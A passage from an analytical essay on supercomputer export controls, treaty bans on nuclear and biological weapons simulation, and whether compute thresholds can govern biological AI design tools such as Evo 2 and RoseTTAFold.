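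*Tech curbs fail to stop China's supercomputing rise* (2026), a commentary from China's state news agency, Xinhua, calls the sanctions "a catalyst for innovation" and says that Chinese engineers redesigned the architecture once foreign chips became unreliable. Xinhua has an obvious interest in portraying American controls as futile, but it is probably right that the controls affected the choice of chips. The defence university had used American processors for Tianhe-1A and Tianhe-2 when it could get them, and a centre whose export licence applications faced a presumption of refusal had good reason to use Chinese ones.

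Some listed centres still preferred American products when they could find them. According to Radio Free Asia's *US-sanctioned Jinan Supercomputing Center still gets Nvidia AI products* (2026), the Jinan centre was acquiring them in November 2026, five years after its listing.

### Prevention, delay and cost

There is little evidence that the controls prevented weapons development. They could not have stopped a state from building a simple first weapon. India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons in 1998 while the controls were in force, and Russia already had its arsenal.

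China is the most important case, because the Energy Department ranked it as the state with the most to gain from powerful computers. The Chinese supercomputer TaihuLight ran at about 90,000 times the speed thought necessary for complete three-dimensional warhead models, and about 900 times the speed of the machine the department had wanted for itself by 2004. If a shortage of computing power ever held back Chinese weapons designers, it ended by 2016 at the latest, provided they could use the national supercomputing centres.

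Delay is more plausible, and was most likely in the years just after testing stopped. In the late 1990s, neither China's own computers nor the American ones it could buy without a licence could have run a three-dimensional model in a reasonable time. But it is uncertain when China had codes good enough to need faster computers. If the codes were not ready until 2005, a shortage of computers in 1997 did little to slow the programme.

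The main government and academic studies do not settle whether the controls slowed weapons programmes. Goodman and colleagues looked for workable control thresholds. GAO criticised them for not assessing how countries of concern could use the computers, but did not make that assessment itself. The Energy Department's 1998 study, as GAO summarised it, examined which programmes could gain from more computing, not how much time any of them had lost.

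Russia was an estimated 3 to 10 years behind in building computers, which is a rough upper limit on how long the controls could have delayed its weapons programme. Any delay to its warheads was probably much shorter, because designers could do useful work on older machines and draw on Russia's test data. The evidence on individual purchases is better, and it reflects poorly on the policy. India's weather forecasters waited more than three years for their Cray, and the institute in Bangalore never got one, while Arzamas-16 got its IBM computers about eight months after IBM applied for a licence.

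The evidence is strongest that the controls made computing more expensive and laborious. Soviet mathematicians spent years compensating for slow machines, India and China had to write their own system software, and the Chinese weapons academy had to buy through resellers. Goodman and colleagues thought this a legitimate aim, writing that the United States benefits when potential adversaries can get technology only at "greater cost, effort, delay, and uncertainty" than Americans do.

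They also warned that the extra cost of evading the controls falls quickly once a type of computer becomes uncontrollable. The known sums for Arzamas-16's IBM computers and for PARAM were already small for a government. The larger burden was on skilled people, which would have mattered most to a country with few programmers, but the Soviet Union and China had many.

Even in 1995, the authors doubted that the policy was doing much to slow military work beyond nuclear weapons. Many newer uses, such as command and control, depended on fast communications, which the MTOPS rating barely reflected. They wrote that the government "should not delude itself that this policy is retarding such applications".

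Better evidence about warheads would have to come from the laboratories. Records of which calculations Arzamas-16 postponed in the 1980s, or of when the Beijing institute first ran a three-dimensional model, would help separate the effect of the controls from the effects of money, software and test data.

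## Prohibiting weapons simulation by treaty

Export controls restricted the sale of computers. Some buyers promised in safeguards plans not to use an American computer for weapons work, but the controls did not stop a state from simulating a warhead on any other computer it owned. To stop the simulation itself, other governments would have needed the state to promise not to run it.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 prohibits nuclear explosions. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran explicitly prohibited computer models of nuclear weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 prohibits the development of biological weapons by any method.

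### Why the test ban left simulation lawful

The *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (1996), as reproduced by the Centre for International Law, bans its parties from carrying out nuclear weapon test explosions or any other nuclear explosions. Each party must also prevent such explosions on its territory and may not encourage them elsewhere. The treaty does not cover calculations of how a warhead would explode, because a calculation is not an explosion.

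Negotiators based the wording on the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963, according to the American analysis of the treaty in the Federation of American Scientists' *Article I*. The same analysis lists computer modelling among the weapons activities the United States would continue, along with laboratory experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion.

The nuclear powers would probably not have accepted a test ban that also covered simulation. When President Clinton committed the United States to a complete ban on test explosions in August 1995, he made stockpile stewardship, which relies on simulation, a condition of American support. France, which carried out its last test in January 1996, was also preparing a simulation programme. Such a ban would also have been very hard to verify. Other states can detect an explosion from abroad, but to find a forbidden calculation they would have needed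 to read the files of the nuclear powers' weapons laboratories.

India objected to this outcome. The Acronym Institute's *A Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1997) describes how the five recognised nuclear powers settled much of the treaty's scope among themselves, leaving the non-aligned states to press their views through the preamble, on which India's ambassador, Arundhati Ghose, submitted a paper in January 1996. That June she told the Conference on Disarmament, the Geneva body that negotiated the treaty, that explosions were only one of the technologies the nuclear powers had. She argued that they could use computer simulation and data from their past tests to develop new kinds of weapons under the ban.

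Ghose had a point, because a treaty that banned explosions but allowed simulation favoured the countries with the most test data. But she probably overstated what they could do with that data. Their old tests are a poor check on a new kind of weapon, so the ban also limits the nuclear powers.

India's position was also self-interested. It wanted the nuclear powers to commit to a timetable for disarmament, and it refused to give up its own option to test while they kept their arsenals. India tested in May 1998, within two years of Ghose's speech, and its government announced that one purpose was to gather data for better computer simulation of its designs. It then declared a moratorium on further tests, and so had begun to adopt the approach she had criticised.

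India blocked agreement in Geneva, so the treaty's supporters took the text to the United Nations General Assembly, which adopted it on 10 September 1996. Reaching Critical Will's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT)* explains that the treaty will take effect only after 44 named states with nuclear reactors have ratified it. The United States, China and India are among those that have not, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Nuclear Weapon Testing Treaties* (2026) listed the treaty as not in force in April 2026.

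The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has not entered into force, but its monitoring network is operating. The treaty provides for 321 stations and 16 laboratories around the world. Seismic stations record shocks in the ground, and others detect sound in the oceans or very low-frequency sound in the air. The rest sample the air for radioactive particles, and some also for radioactive gases. In October 2006 the network detected North Korea's first test, which had a yield of less than a kiloton, and a station in northern Canada later picked up radioactive xenon from it.

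If the treaty enters into force, member states will also be able to request an inspection, which at least 30 of the 51 members of its Executive Council would have to approve. Inspectors could search up to 1,000 square kilometres, but only for evidence that an explosion had taken place, so they would have no right to examine a laboratory's codes. The monitoring network could not detect simulations either, because simulating an explosion on a computer does not disturb the ground or the air.

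### Section T of the Iran agreement

In July 2015, Iran agreed with six powers and the European Union to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The agreement, the *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*, was not a treaty, and its text describes Iran's measures as voluntary. The UN Security Council endorsed the agreement in *Resolution 2231* (2015), which reproduces it as an annex.

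Section T of Annex I bars Iran from activities that could help it develop a nuclear explosive device. The first activity listed is "designing, developing, acquiring, or using computer models to simulate nuclear explosive devices".

The ban applied to computers of any speed. This made sense for a state that had never tested a weapon, because the US Energy Department had found in 1998 that personal computers were adequate for a new nuclear state's simple designs. Iran could ask the Joint Commission, made up of the parties to the agreement, to approve non-nuclear uses of some of the listed equipment, but the clause on computer models had no such exception.

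Albright and Heinonen (2017) argued in *Iran's Military Sites and the Nuclear Deal* that Section T closed a loophole in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. That treaty forbids Iran from manufacturing nuclear weapons but does not define manufacture, so a state could claim that it had only done calculations.

Iran had probably already done such work. In December 2015 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear programmes for the United Nations, concluded that Iran had modelled a nuclear explosive device on computers before 2004 and again between 2005 and 2009. The agency called the calculations incomplete and fragmented, and noted that some of the modelling could also apply to conventional explosives. It drew on information from member states and its own enquiries, since routine inspections of Iran's uranium would not have revealed computer modelling, which involves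 no nuclear material.

### Whether anyone could verify it

In 2017 the parties argued in public about whether the IAEA had the authority and the means to verify Section T. President Trump had to decide by mid-October whether to certify the agreement to Congress, and critics of the agreement cited the section as a commitment that nobody was checking.

Russia denied that the IAEA had the authority to verify Section T, because the section does not mention the agency. Western governments and the IAEA disagreed. Blanc (2017), who had coordinated the agreement's implementation at the US State Department, sided with them in *There Is No Crisis in JCPOA Section T*. He pointed out that the agency's August 2017 report had covered its verification of Section T.

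The text favours the Western reading. Its preface includes a request for the IAEA to monitor and verify the agreement's nuclear measures, with no exception for Section T. Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, told the Russian news agency TASS that anyone with questions could raise them in the Joint Commission. Iran Watch's *Ambassador Haley on IAEA Inspections* (2017) reports that Nikki Haley, the American ambassador to the United Nations, responded to the Russian position by saying the agreement would mean little unless the parties understood its terms the same way.

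The agency's tools were a harder problem. Its director general, Yukiya Amano, called them "limited" in a Reuters interview carried by Business Recorder. He said that in other parts of the agreement Iran had promised to declare its activities, place them under safeguards or give inspectors access, but he saw no such promise in Section T.

Declarations give inspectors something to check. If Iran declares how much uranium it has, inspectors can weigh it, and a shortfall is evidence of a breach. Without a declaration about computer models, inspectors have to find a program and then prove what it is for.

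That November, Amano suggested that Iran could provide a baseline declaration of its relevant technology (Manson, 2017, *U.N. Nuclear Agency Counters Trump Objections to Iran Deal*). If Iran had listed its relevant codes and computers, any code or computer missing from the list would have been suspicious, whatever it calculated. But Iran had always denied having a weapons programme, and an honest list of its past models might have contradicted that.

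Access to military sites attracted more attention. Albright and Heinonen complained that Iranian officials had declared these sites off limits and that the IAEA had published at best a general statement about its work on Section T. Amano replied that inspectors had been to every location they needed to visit, and that people exaggerated the value of visits to military sites. Brookings' *Preventing Iranian nuclear weapons work* (2017) found some merit in the criticisms but called them exaggerated.

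Amano was probably right that visits had limited value for checking on computer models. If Iran objected to a visit to an undeclared site, settling the matter under the agreement could take up to 24 days. Traces of uranium are hard to remove in that time, but a technician can move or delete a program in an afternoon. If inspectors did find the program, Iran could say it modelled conventional explosives. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Iran's Likely Violations of Section T*, which argues that Iran has probably broken the ban since 2016, warns that cover stories for such modelling are often hard to see through.

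Section T was still useful as a legal standard. If a defector or an intelligence agency had revealed a recent Iranian warhead code, the other parties would not have needed to argue over whether Iran had begun to manufacture a weapon. Such evidence occasionally turns up. In 2018 Israeli agents took a large archive of nuclear weapons documents from a warehouse in Tehran, although most described work done before 2004, long before the agreement.

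The United States left the agreement in 2018, and Iran began to exceed its limits the following year. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites, and Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA. Britain, France and Germany then used a procedure in Resolution 2231 to bring back the older UN sanctions, which returned in late September. On 18 October, when the resolution had been due to expire, Iran declared that all restrictions on its nuclear programme had ended. Russia and China also rejected the return of the sanctions.

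Unlike the limits on uranium enrichment, Section T had no end date, but it ended with the rest of the agreement. The restored UN resolutions require Iran to suspend enrichment and do not single out computer models. That left the Non-Proliferation Treaty's general ban on manufacturing nuclear weapons, which still has the gap that Section T had closed.

### The Biological Weapons Convention and work on a computer

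By the end of 2025 the Biological Weapons Convention had 190 parties, according to SIPRI's *Biological weapons and health security threats*. Under Article I, they may never develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or keep "microbial or other biological agents, or toxins whatever their origin or method of production" unless the types and quantities suit a peaceful purpose, such as medicine or protection against disease. The article also forbids weapons, equipment and means of delivery designed to use these agents for hostile purposes.

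Specialists call this approach the general purpose criterion. It prohibits everything relevant to the convention unless someone holds it for a permitted purpose, in types and quantities that fit that purpose (CBW Events, *The BWC Working Group*, 2026). A hospital may therefore keep a small amount of a toxin as a medicine, but a government may not keep a tonne of it with no medical use.

Article I applies less clearly to work that exists only on a computer. Suppose a government laboratory uses a biological design tool to work out the sequence of a new toxin, saves the file and makes nothing. Read narrowly, the article does not prohibit this, because a file is neither an agent nor a toxin. But the article forbids states to "develop" agents and toxins as well as to produce them, and development normally starts with a design, so on a broader reading the laboratory may have broken it.

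The convention's history favours the broader reading. In 2011 the BWC Seventh Review Conference reaffirmed that Article I applies to all relevant scientific and technological developments, in the life sciences and other fields. *The Biological Weapons Convention in the Age of Synthetic Nucleic Acids* (Alexanian, Berman and colleagues, 2026) uses that statement to argue that the convention covers synthetic DNA. It adds that the treaty's drafters chose open-ended words and provided for regular reviews of new science, and that international law applies to new technologies unless a treaty excludes them.

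Their argument is about molecules and would need another step to cover files. It answers the objection that the method is new, but not that the laboratory has no agent. To answer the second objection, a lawyer would have to rely on the word "develop". The article does not define the word or mention research, so a state could claim that its design was a study and not the start of a weapon.

James Revill, a specialist in biological arms control, told SIGNAL Media that the Biological Weapons Convention's broad definition, based on intent, lets it cover technologies that would have been very difficult to predict. A competition paper published by NTI (2025), an American organisation that works on nuclear and biological threats, argues instead that states should widen the definition of a biological weapon to include digital systems and code designed to produce biological agents for hostile purposes.

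An amendment would settle whether the convention covers files, but it would not make hostile work easier to recognise, because a defence laboratory might design the same toxin to develop a treatment. With physical agents, inspectors can compare the amount with the stated purpose, and a tonne of toxin is hard to justify. They cannot do this with a design, since one copy is as useful as a thousand. Even under the broader reading, the convention would prohibit the design only if it was part of work on a weapon, and evidence of that would have to come from orders, budgets, witnesses or the state's later actions.

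Article III of the Biological Weapons Convention forbids a state to help anyone make a biological weapon, so giving a toxin design to another country's weapons programme would probably break it even if the first country never made the toxin. Article IV requires governments to take the measures necessary to prevent prohibited activities on their territory, including those of private companies and individuals.

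### Talks about verification

The convention has no body that checks compliance. According to the Lieber Institute's *Biological Weapons*, a state that suspects a breach can ask for consultations under Article V or complain to the UN Security Council under Article VI. Russia tried both in 2022, when it accused the United States and Ukraine of running biological weapons laboratories. CBW Events reports that the consultations ended without consensus and that the Security Council rejected Russia's draft resolution. The Lieber Institute considers the accusations false. Even a true accusation might have failed, because any permanent member of the council can veto an investigation.

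Governments began negotiating a binding verification protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) in the 1990s, but the talks collapsed in 2001. In 2022 they set up a working group to strengthen the whole convention, with compliance and verification as one of its seven subjects. The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) proposed a separate group on verification, which does not yet exist, to consider mandatory declarations, inspections, remote checks and investigations of alleged breaches.

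By February 2026 states had reached a clear consensus that the next review conference, in 2027, should create the new group, but they disagreed about what it should discuss. The Ninth Review Conference in 2022 had used the phrase "possible legally-binding measures", and delegates argued about whether to keep that wording. The United States wanted verification to concentrate on Articles I and II, the second of which requires states to destroy existing weapons. Others wanted to include the article on peaceful cooperation.

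At the August session, the United States again questioned the reference to legally binding measures. On 21 August the Dutch delegate leading the talks on verification proposed topics that followed the structure of Article I. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, they covered prohibited activities, agents and toxins and their quantities, and equipment and means of delivery. He said the text was deliberately general to avoid prescribing too much of what experts should discuss, and delegates accepted it. Computer-aided design could come up under prohibited activities.

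The agreement is provisional, however, because the group works by consensus and any state can reopen the text until all of it is settled. By the end of the August session, delegates had agreed on about 93.5 per cent of the draft, some of it only informally, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). Iran and Russia had raised objections in recent sessions. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who had chaired the 2022 conference, warned that the process might collapse without an agreement.

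The group scheduled its last session for 7 to 11 December 2026. Under the October 2025 draft, the new verification group would report to the review conference after next, which delegates expect in 2032. Unless governments call a special conference sooner, inspectors are unlikely to have any powers under the convention before then.

### What an inspector could observe

The three agreements would treat work on a computer differently, and they would leave an inspector with different evidence.

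| | Test ban treaty | Section T | Biological Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it prohibits | An event: a nuclear explosion | An activity: making, acquiring or using computer models of nuclear weapons | A purpose: developing or holding biological agents without a peaceful reason |
| Work done only on a computer | Lawful | Prohibited | Depends on the purpose, and lawyers could dispute whether it counts as development |
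| Evidence that reaches other countries | Ground shock, sound and radioactive material | None | None from a design |
| Evidence on site | Physical traces of an explosion | Programs and logs, if nobody has deleted them | Stocks and equipment, or design files that may look like ordinary research |
| Who checks | A working monitoring network, with inspections only after entry into force | The IAEA, whose authority Russia disputed | Nobody |
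| Status in late 2026 | Not in force | Iran declared the restrictions over in October 2025 | In force |

The test ban is the easiest to verify because evidence of a test leaves the country whether or not the government cooperates, but it covers the least computer work. Section T of the Iran nuclear deal covered all warhead simulation, but Iran would have held the evidence. The Biological Weapons Convention covers any work that counts as weapons development, and an inspector would need to know the purpose of the work.

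Biological inspections are difficult, according to Georgetown Security Studies Review, because weapons work often looks the same as legitimate research, companies want to protect their technology, and a laboratory can clean up before inspectors arrive. Design files are even easier to remove than laboratory equipment, and they do not have to be stored in the building.

Amano's proposal for Iran could help here, because the draft mandate for the new biological group also includes mandatory declarations. If states had to declare their biological defence programmes and the computer design work within them, inspectors could treat an undeclared project as a breach without first proving its purpose. If the declarations covered only laboratories and stocks, a state could do the design work elsewhere and still submit a complete declaration.

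## Deciding whether biological design needs computing that can be controlled

An inspector can learn little from a design file, so governments might prefer to control something physical, such as the computers that biological designers use. Testing that idea against the Stanford study's three premises means asking whether important weapons work in biology needs the computers, whether states or groups of concern could use them, and whether suppliers can withhold them.

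States ran biological weapons programmes long before biological design tools existed, much as the United States built its first atomic bombs without supercomputers. A simple biological weapon therefore does not require AI. Moulange, Alexanian and colleagues (2023) argued in *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools* that the tools could still help someone make a more harmful weapon, or make one with fewer experiments, though they knew of no public record of anyone using such a tool to cause harm.

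### How much computing the tools have used

During training, an AI model repeatedly predicts hidden parts of its data, and the training program adjusts the model's weights, also called parameters, to reduce the errors. Training compute is the total number of operations this takes, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). An MTOPS rating instead measures a computer's speed, and even a slow computer can reach any total if it runs long enough.

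For many models, researchers estimate the total with a rule that *Genomic Next-Token Predictors are In-Context Learners* (2025) calls the standard estimate:

training compute = 6 × number of parameters × number of tokens

Of the biological models in the table below, Evo 2 took the most computing to train. The Arc Institute, a Californian research organisation, trained it on DNA from across the living world. Evo 2 has 40.3 billion parameters and trained on 9.3 trillion tokens, which are units of training data such as single letters of DNA. The rule therefore gives about 2.25 × 10²⁴ operations for its training.

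RoseTTAFold, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape, is near the low end of the range. Moulange and colleagues estimated that its developers used at most 3.7 × 10²⁰ operations, on eight chips for four weeks. Renting those chips in 2023 would have cost about $10,000.

The other estimates in the table come from two papers. *ProtModernBERT* (Martínez, Flechas Manrique and colleagues, 2026) gives the figures for ProtModernBERT and ProtBERT, and *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (Brixi, Durrant and colleagues) gives the rest.

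| Model | Trained on | Training compute (FLOP) | Compared with 10²³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoseTTAFold | Proteins | 3.7 × 10²⁰ at most | 270 times less |
| ProtModernBERT | Proteins | 5.8 × 10²⁰ | 170 times less |
| ProtBERT | Proteins | 6.0 × 10²¹ | 17 times less |
| Evo 1 | DNA | 1.26 × 10²² | 8 times less |
| xTrimo, largest version | Proteins | 6.0 × 10²³ | 6 times more |
| ESM3, largest version | Proteins | 1.07 × 10²⁴ | 11 times more |
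| Evo 2, largest version | DNA | 2.25 × 10²⁴ | 22 times more |
| Llama 3.1, largest version | Mostly text | 3.64 × 10²⁵ | 364 times more |

Llama 3.1 is a general language model, included for comparison. The figures are approximate, and estimates for the same model can differ by about a factor of two.

Most biological models are small. Epoch AI, an American research group, surveyed 1,196 models in *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* and found compute estimates for only a small subset, ranging from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁴ FLOP. It estimated that the largest runs cost in the high millions of dollars and used about a hundredth as much compute as the leading general models.

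The amount of computing needed for a given result is also falling. Martínez and colleagues trained ProtModernBERT in 20 hours on 96 chips. It matched or came close to ProtBERT on their tests with a tenth of the training compute, mainly because of its newer design. Goodman and colleagues had seen the same thing in American defence computing. A computing threshold that covers a tool today may therefore miss an equivalent one next year.

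More computing does not reliably produce a better biological model. In *AI for Biologists*, a review of the field, Cai, Kleist and colleagues (2026) report that larger protein models do not consistently predict the effects of mutations better than smaller ones. Martínez and colleagues found that a small version of the protein model ESM2 often beat ProtBERT with about a seventh of the compute, and they suspected that ESM2's developers had chosen better data and training methods. Size does help with some tasks. The largest xTrimo model outperformed a 15-billion-parameter ESM2 on most benchmarks.

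Trends in the training compute of biological models fit this mixed picture. Villalobos and Atanasov found in *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage* (2025) that it grew quickly from 2017 to 2021 and then more slowly. Epoch AI puts recent growth at about 3.7 times a year for the largest protein language models, which learn from sequences in general. Specialised models, which predict one property such as structure, use roughly a tenth as much compute, and their compute has grown about 2.2 times a year. The slowdown suggests that many biologists saw limited benefit in larger runs, though university laboratories may also have lacked the money.

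### The 10²³ reporting line

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI set a separate reporting threshold for biology. Until the Commerce Department wrote its own definition, developers had to report to the government on any model that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. For models trained on "primarily biological sequence data", the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower, according to Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives*. Developers had to describe their cybersecurity and their red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model reveal dangerous abilities, but they did not need a licence.

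The threshold counted total operations, which removed one weakness of the supercomputer controls. In the 1990s, a buyer could get around the MTOPS limit by linking several computers that were each below it, but splitting a training run among many small machines does not reduce the total number of operations. However, the government would have had to rely on the developer to report that number, because outsiders cannot easily see it.

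Most of the tools also fell below the order's compute threshold for reporting. RoseTTAFold used 270 times less compute than the threshold. In 2024, Epoch AI examined nearly a hundred biological sequence models, identified xTrimo's largest version as above the threshold, and found more than a dozen others within a factor of ten of the threshold. Researchers at Tsinghua University and the Chinese company BioMap had trained xTrimo in China, so an American reporting rule would probably not have applied to it. ESM3 and Evo 2 later exceeded the threshold.

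The word "primarily" left another gap. Galactica, a language model for scientists, was trained with more than 10²³ operations, partly on protein and gene databases, but most of its training data was text. A larger general model could train on far more biological data. Public databases hold roughly 7 billion protein sequences, which come to about 2 trillion tokens if they average 300 amino acids and each amino acid is one token. A general model trained with 10²⁵ operations typically uses about 10 trillion tokens, so its training data could include every known protein and still be four-fifths something else.

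The line has also become easier to reach. *Thomson* (2026), a paper on the further training of general language models, reports using about 4.6 × 10²³ operations in 88,000 chip-hours on Nvidia B200s. At that rate, a single server with eight of the chips would pass 10²³ operations in about 100 days. A laboratory could therefore cross the line without a large data centre, and might not think of itself as the kind of developer the order was meant to cover.

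President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office, in January 2025 (Caputo 2025, *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*). The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, more than four times as many as Evo 2 used. The European Commission can also designate a model below that level as posing a systemic risk. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that ESM3 belongs in this category. The paper focuses on ESM3's small open version because a malicious user could copy and run that version most easily.

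### The same work on a 1996 computer

The 1996 limit for civilian buyers in China was 7,000 MTOPS, or 7 billion operations a second. At that speed, RoseTTAFold's 3.7 × 10²⁰ operations would take about 1,700 years. A modern AI chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second would finish them in a little over four days.

The table repeats the calculation for some of the other machines whose speeds have already come up.

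| Computer | Operations a second | Time to train RoseTTAFold | Time to train Evo 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 limit for civilian buyers in China | 7 billion | 1,700 years | 10 million years |
| 2002 limit | 190 billion | 62 years | 375,000 years |
| ASCI Red | 3 trillion | 4 years | 24,000 years |
| One modern AI chip | 1,000 trillion | 4 days | 71 years |
| 2,000 modern AI chips | 2 million trillion | 3 minutes | 13 days |

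The figures mix different kinds of operation. The speeds quoted for AI chips are for numbers of 16 bits or fewer, and Moulange and colleagues assumed 16-bit numbers for RoseTTAFold. The old CTP formula, however, counted a 16-bit operation as half an operation. Correcting for this would change the comparison by a factor that is small next to the difference in speed, since the modern chip is about 140,000 times as fast as the 1996 computer.

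The calculation also assumes that every machine runs at its peak speed. The chips that trained ProtModernBERT averaged 48 per cent of peak, and *Thomson* reports rates between 30 and 85 per cent for different stages of training. At 30 per cent, the four days become two weeks. The gap is larger for Evo 2, which the table lists at 13 days. Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code* says that training took several months on more than 2,000 chips. The institute also trained smaller versions, and no team keeps that many chips busy all the time.

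Even with these corrections, the two technologies have very different histories. In 1996 nobody could have trained RoseTTAFold in a reasonable time. Even ASCI Red, at the 3 trillion operations a second it later reached, would have needed about four years. Controlling supercomputers would therefore have controlled such a tool very effectively, had anyone known how to build it. By 2023 the same work needed eight chips and $10,000. Moulange and colleagues concluded that restricting access to computing was impractical for most biological design tools.

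In the Stanford researchers' terms, the computers needed to train a small tool are now well below the level that governments can control. A threshold low enough to cover RoseTTAFold would also cover thousands of ordinary university laboratories doing almost entirely harmless work.

### Running a model that someone else has trained

People can usually use a biological design tool without training one. Training Evo 2 took about six operations per parameter for each token, while running it takes about two. To read a sequence of a million DNA letters, the largest version needs roughly 2 × 40.3 billion × 1 million operations, or 8 × 10¹⁶, which would take a modern AI chip 80 seconds at peak speed. Training that version took about 28 million times as much computing.

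The 7,000 MTOPS computer would have needed more than four months for the same task, so the old limits would have seriously hindered even running a large model.

For long sequences, memory is a greater problem than speed, and the old CTP and APP ratings left it out. According to *Near-Lossless Model Compression Enables Longer Context Inference in DNA Large Language Models* (2025), even the seven-billion-parameter version of Evo 2 needs at least eight Nvidia H100 chips to process a million DNA letters at once. A server with eight of them cost $250,000 to $350,000 in 2025. Shorter sequences need much less memory, and the paper proposes compressing the model's working data so that longer ones fit on cheaper hardware.

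The equipment may be expensive, but copying the model costs almost nothing. The Arc Institute published Evo 2's weights, code and training data. According to the institute's *Evo 2*, users had downloaded the model more than 88,000 times from GitHub and more than 100,000 times from Hugging Face, two websites for sharing software and models. In the 1990s, computer manufacturers lost track of products with far fewer installations, even though those were physical machines with serial numbers.

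In Epoch AI's survey, 23 per cent of biological models had published weights and 58 per cent had published the code for running them. Many developers also start from someone else's model. About one in five surveyed models was fine-tuned, meaning that its developers trained an existing model further on a smaller, specialised set of data. ESM2 was the starting point for 58 of them. Martínez and colleagues used one chip to fine-tune all the models they compared.

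The premise about who could use the technology clearly holds for biological design. The United States and China together produced most of the models in the survey, and universities built far more than companies did. Scientists in many countries learn the skills needed to run a protein model as part of their ordinary training, whereas only a few state laboratories knew how to design warheads. Moulange and colleagues still expected misuse to come first from well-resourced groups such as state weapons programmes, because making and delivering a biological weapon remains difficult after the design is finished.

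### Laboratory results as the counterpart of test data

Biologists need laboratory results to know whether to believe their models, much as nuclear designers needed test data. A model can propose thousands of proteins in an afternoon, but somebody has to make and test them. Cai and colleagues cite a study of 614 new proteins that researchers had tested, in which the models' own confidence scores were poor at separating the designs that worked from those that failed.

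A shortage of laboratory results also limits what a model can learn. Of the roughly 7 billion known protein sequences, only a small share come with detailed information about what the protein does. In 2024 the main public archive held about 213,000 experimentally determined structures. A sequence shows that a protein probably exists in nature, but not how stable it is or how tightly it attaches to another molecule. In a later survey, Epoch AI concluded that the amount and quality of data held back biological AI more than computing did, and that computing might matter even less for misuse.

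Evo 2 is an example of a model with plenty of computing but no relevant data, like a new nuclear state that buys a fast computer. Its developers left the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells out of its training data, because they did not want to publish a model that could help design dangerous ones. They trained it with 22 times as much compute as the old reporting threshold, but its predictions about proteins from viruses that infect humans bore no relation to laboratory measurements, and the viral proteins it generated were essentially random. The developers cautioned that others might undo the exclusion by training the model further.

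But the comparison with nuclear test data fails in three ways. First, nuclear test results are secret, whereas biologists publish most of their results, and funders and journals often expect them to. Almost half of the models in Epoch AI's survey came with their training data. Users have downloaded Evo 2's data set more than 48,000 times.

Biologists can also learn from evolution. A protein tends to survive in nature only if it works well enough, so each natural sequence is in effect the record of a successful experiment. Cai and colleagues report that protein models trained only on sequences can predict moderately well how a mutation will affect a protein in the laboratory. Nuclear designers had no such record, and every result they used came from a government-funded experiment.

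Finally, biological experiments can be small, and unlike a nuclear test, they leave nothing for a foreign government to detect. A single laboratory study can measure the effects of a great many mutations to one protein, and ProteinGym, a collection for testing models, contains more than 200 such studies. Researchers are also connecting models to robotic laboratories, which run the experiments a model chooses and send back the results. A biological programme can add to its data every week, while a nuclear state that respects the test ban has a nearly fixed stock of test data.

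The parallel with nuclear simulation holds better for questions about whole organisms. Biological models do best on individual proteins, where the public data are richest. Cai and colleagues report that simple statistical methods often do as well as these models, or better, at predicting how a cell will respond when a gene is switched off, although part of that result may reflect how researchers score the predictions. A weapon's effects depend on how a living body responds and on how people behave. A weapons programme would probably have to run larger and more dangerous experiments to collect useful data on these effects, and intelligence agencies would have a better chance of noticing them.

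On balance, data is a more important limit than computing for specialised tools, as it was for new nuclear states. But much of the data is public, so a government could protect only what scientists have not already released.

### General models and teams of agents

The case for controlling the computers behind large general AI models is stronger. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, point out that training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips in data centres that use a lot of power. Governments can find these data centres and count the chips, and a handful of companies control the main steps in making them. This applies to training runs a hundred times the size of Evo 2's, but not to a laboratory with eight chips.

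General models could matter for biology because they help people use specialised tools. An AI agent is a program built on a general model that plans a task and carries it out in many steps, using other software. Cai and colleagues describe the Virtual Lab, in which several agents acted as a lead scientist and various specialists. They used protein models to design nanobodies, which are small proteins similar to antibodies. Such a team might help someone use protein models they could not operate alone, so a government that controlled access to the general model would also have some control over the use of the specialised ones.

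It is less clear how much the specialised models add. A system called BioReason combines a general model with Evo 2, a specialised one. When asked whether particular changes in DNA cause disease, the general model alone was right 49 per cent of the time, about the same as guessing, while the combined system was right 80 per cent of the time. But when other researchers later scrambled the biological inputs, BioReason was just as accurate as before, so it may have been picking up clues from elsewhere in the questions.

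Computing can also improve results after training. Brixi and colleagues had Evo 2 write a DNA sequence in short pieces, trying many candidates for each piece and keeping those that two other models scored highest. They wanted to control which stretches of the DNA would be open to the cell's machinery. The more candidates they tried, the better the final designs matched the intended pattern. Caputo argues that a threshold on training compute becomes less useful if developers can improve a model's performance by letting it compute for longer each time it is used.

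However, the two models that chose the candidates also scored the finished designs, so the experiment shows that more computing produces designs that score higher on those models, but not that the DNA would behave as predicted in a real cell. The improvement was also roughly logarithmic, so each further gain of the same size requires several times as much computing as the one before. A programme with modest resources could therefore get much of the benefit.

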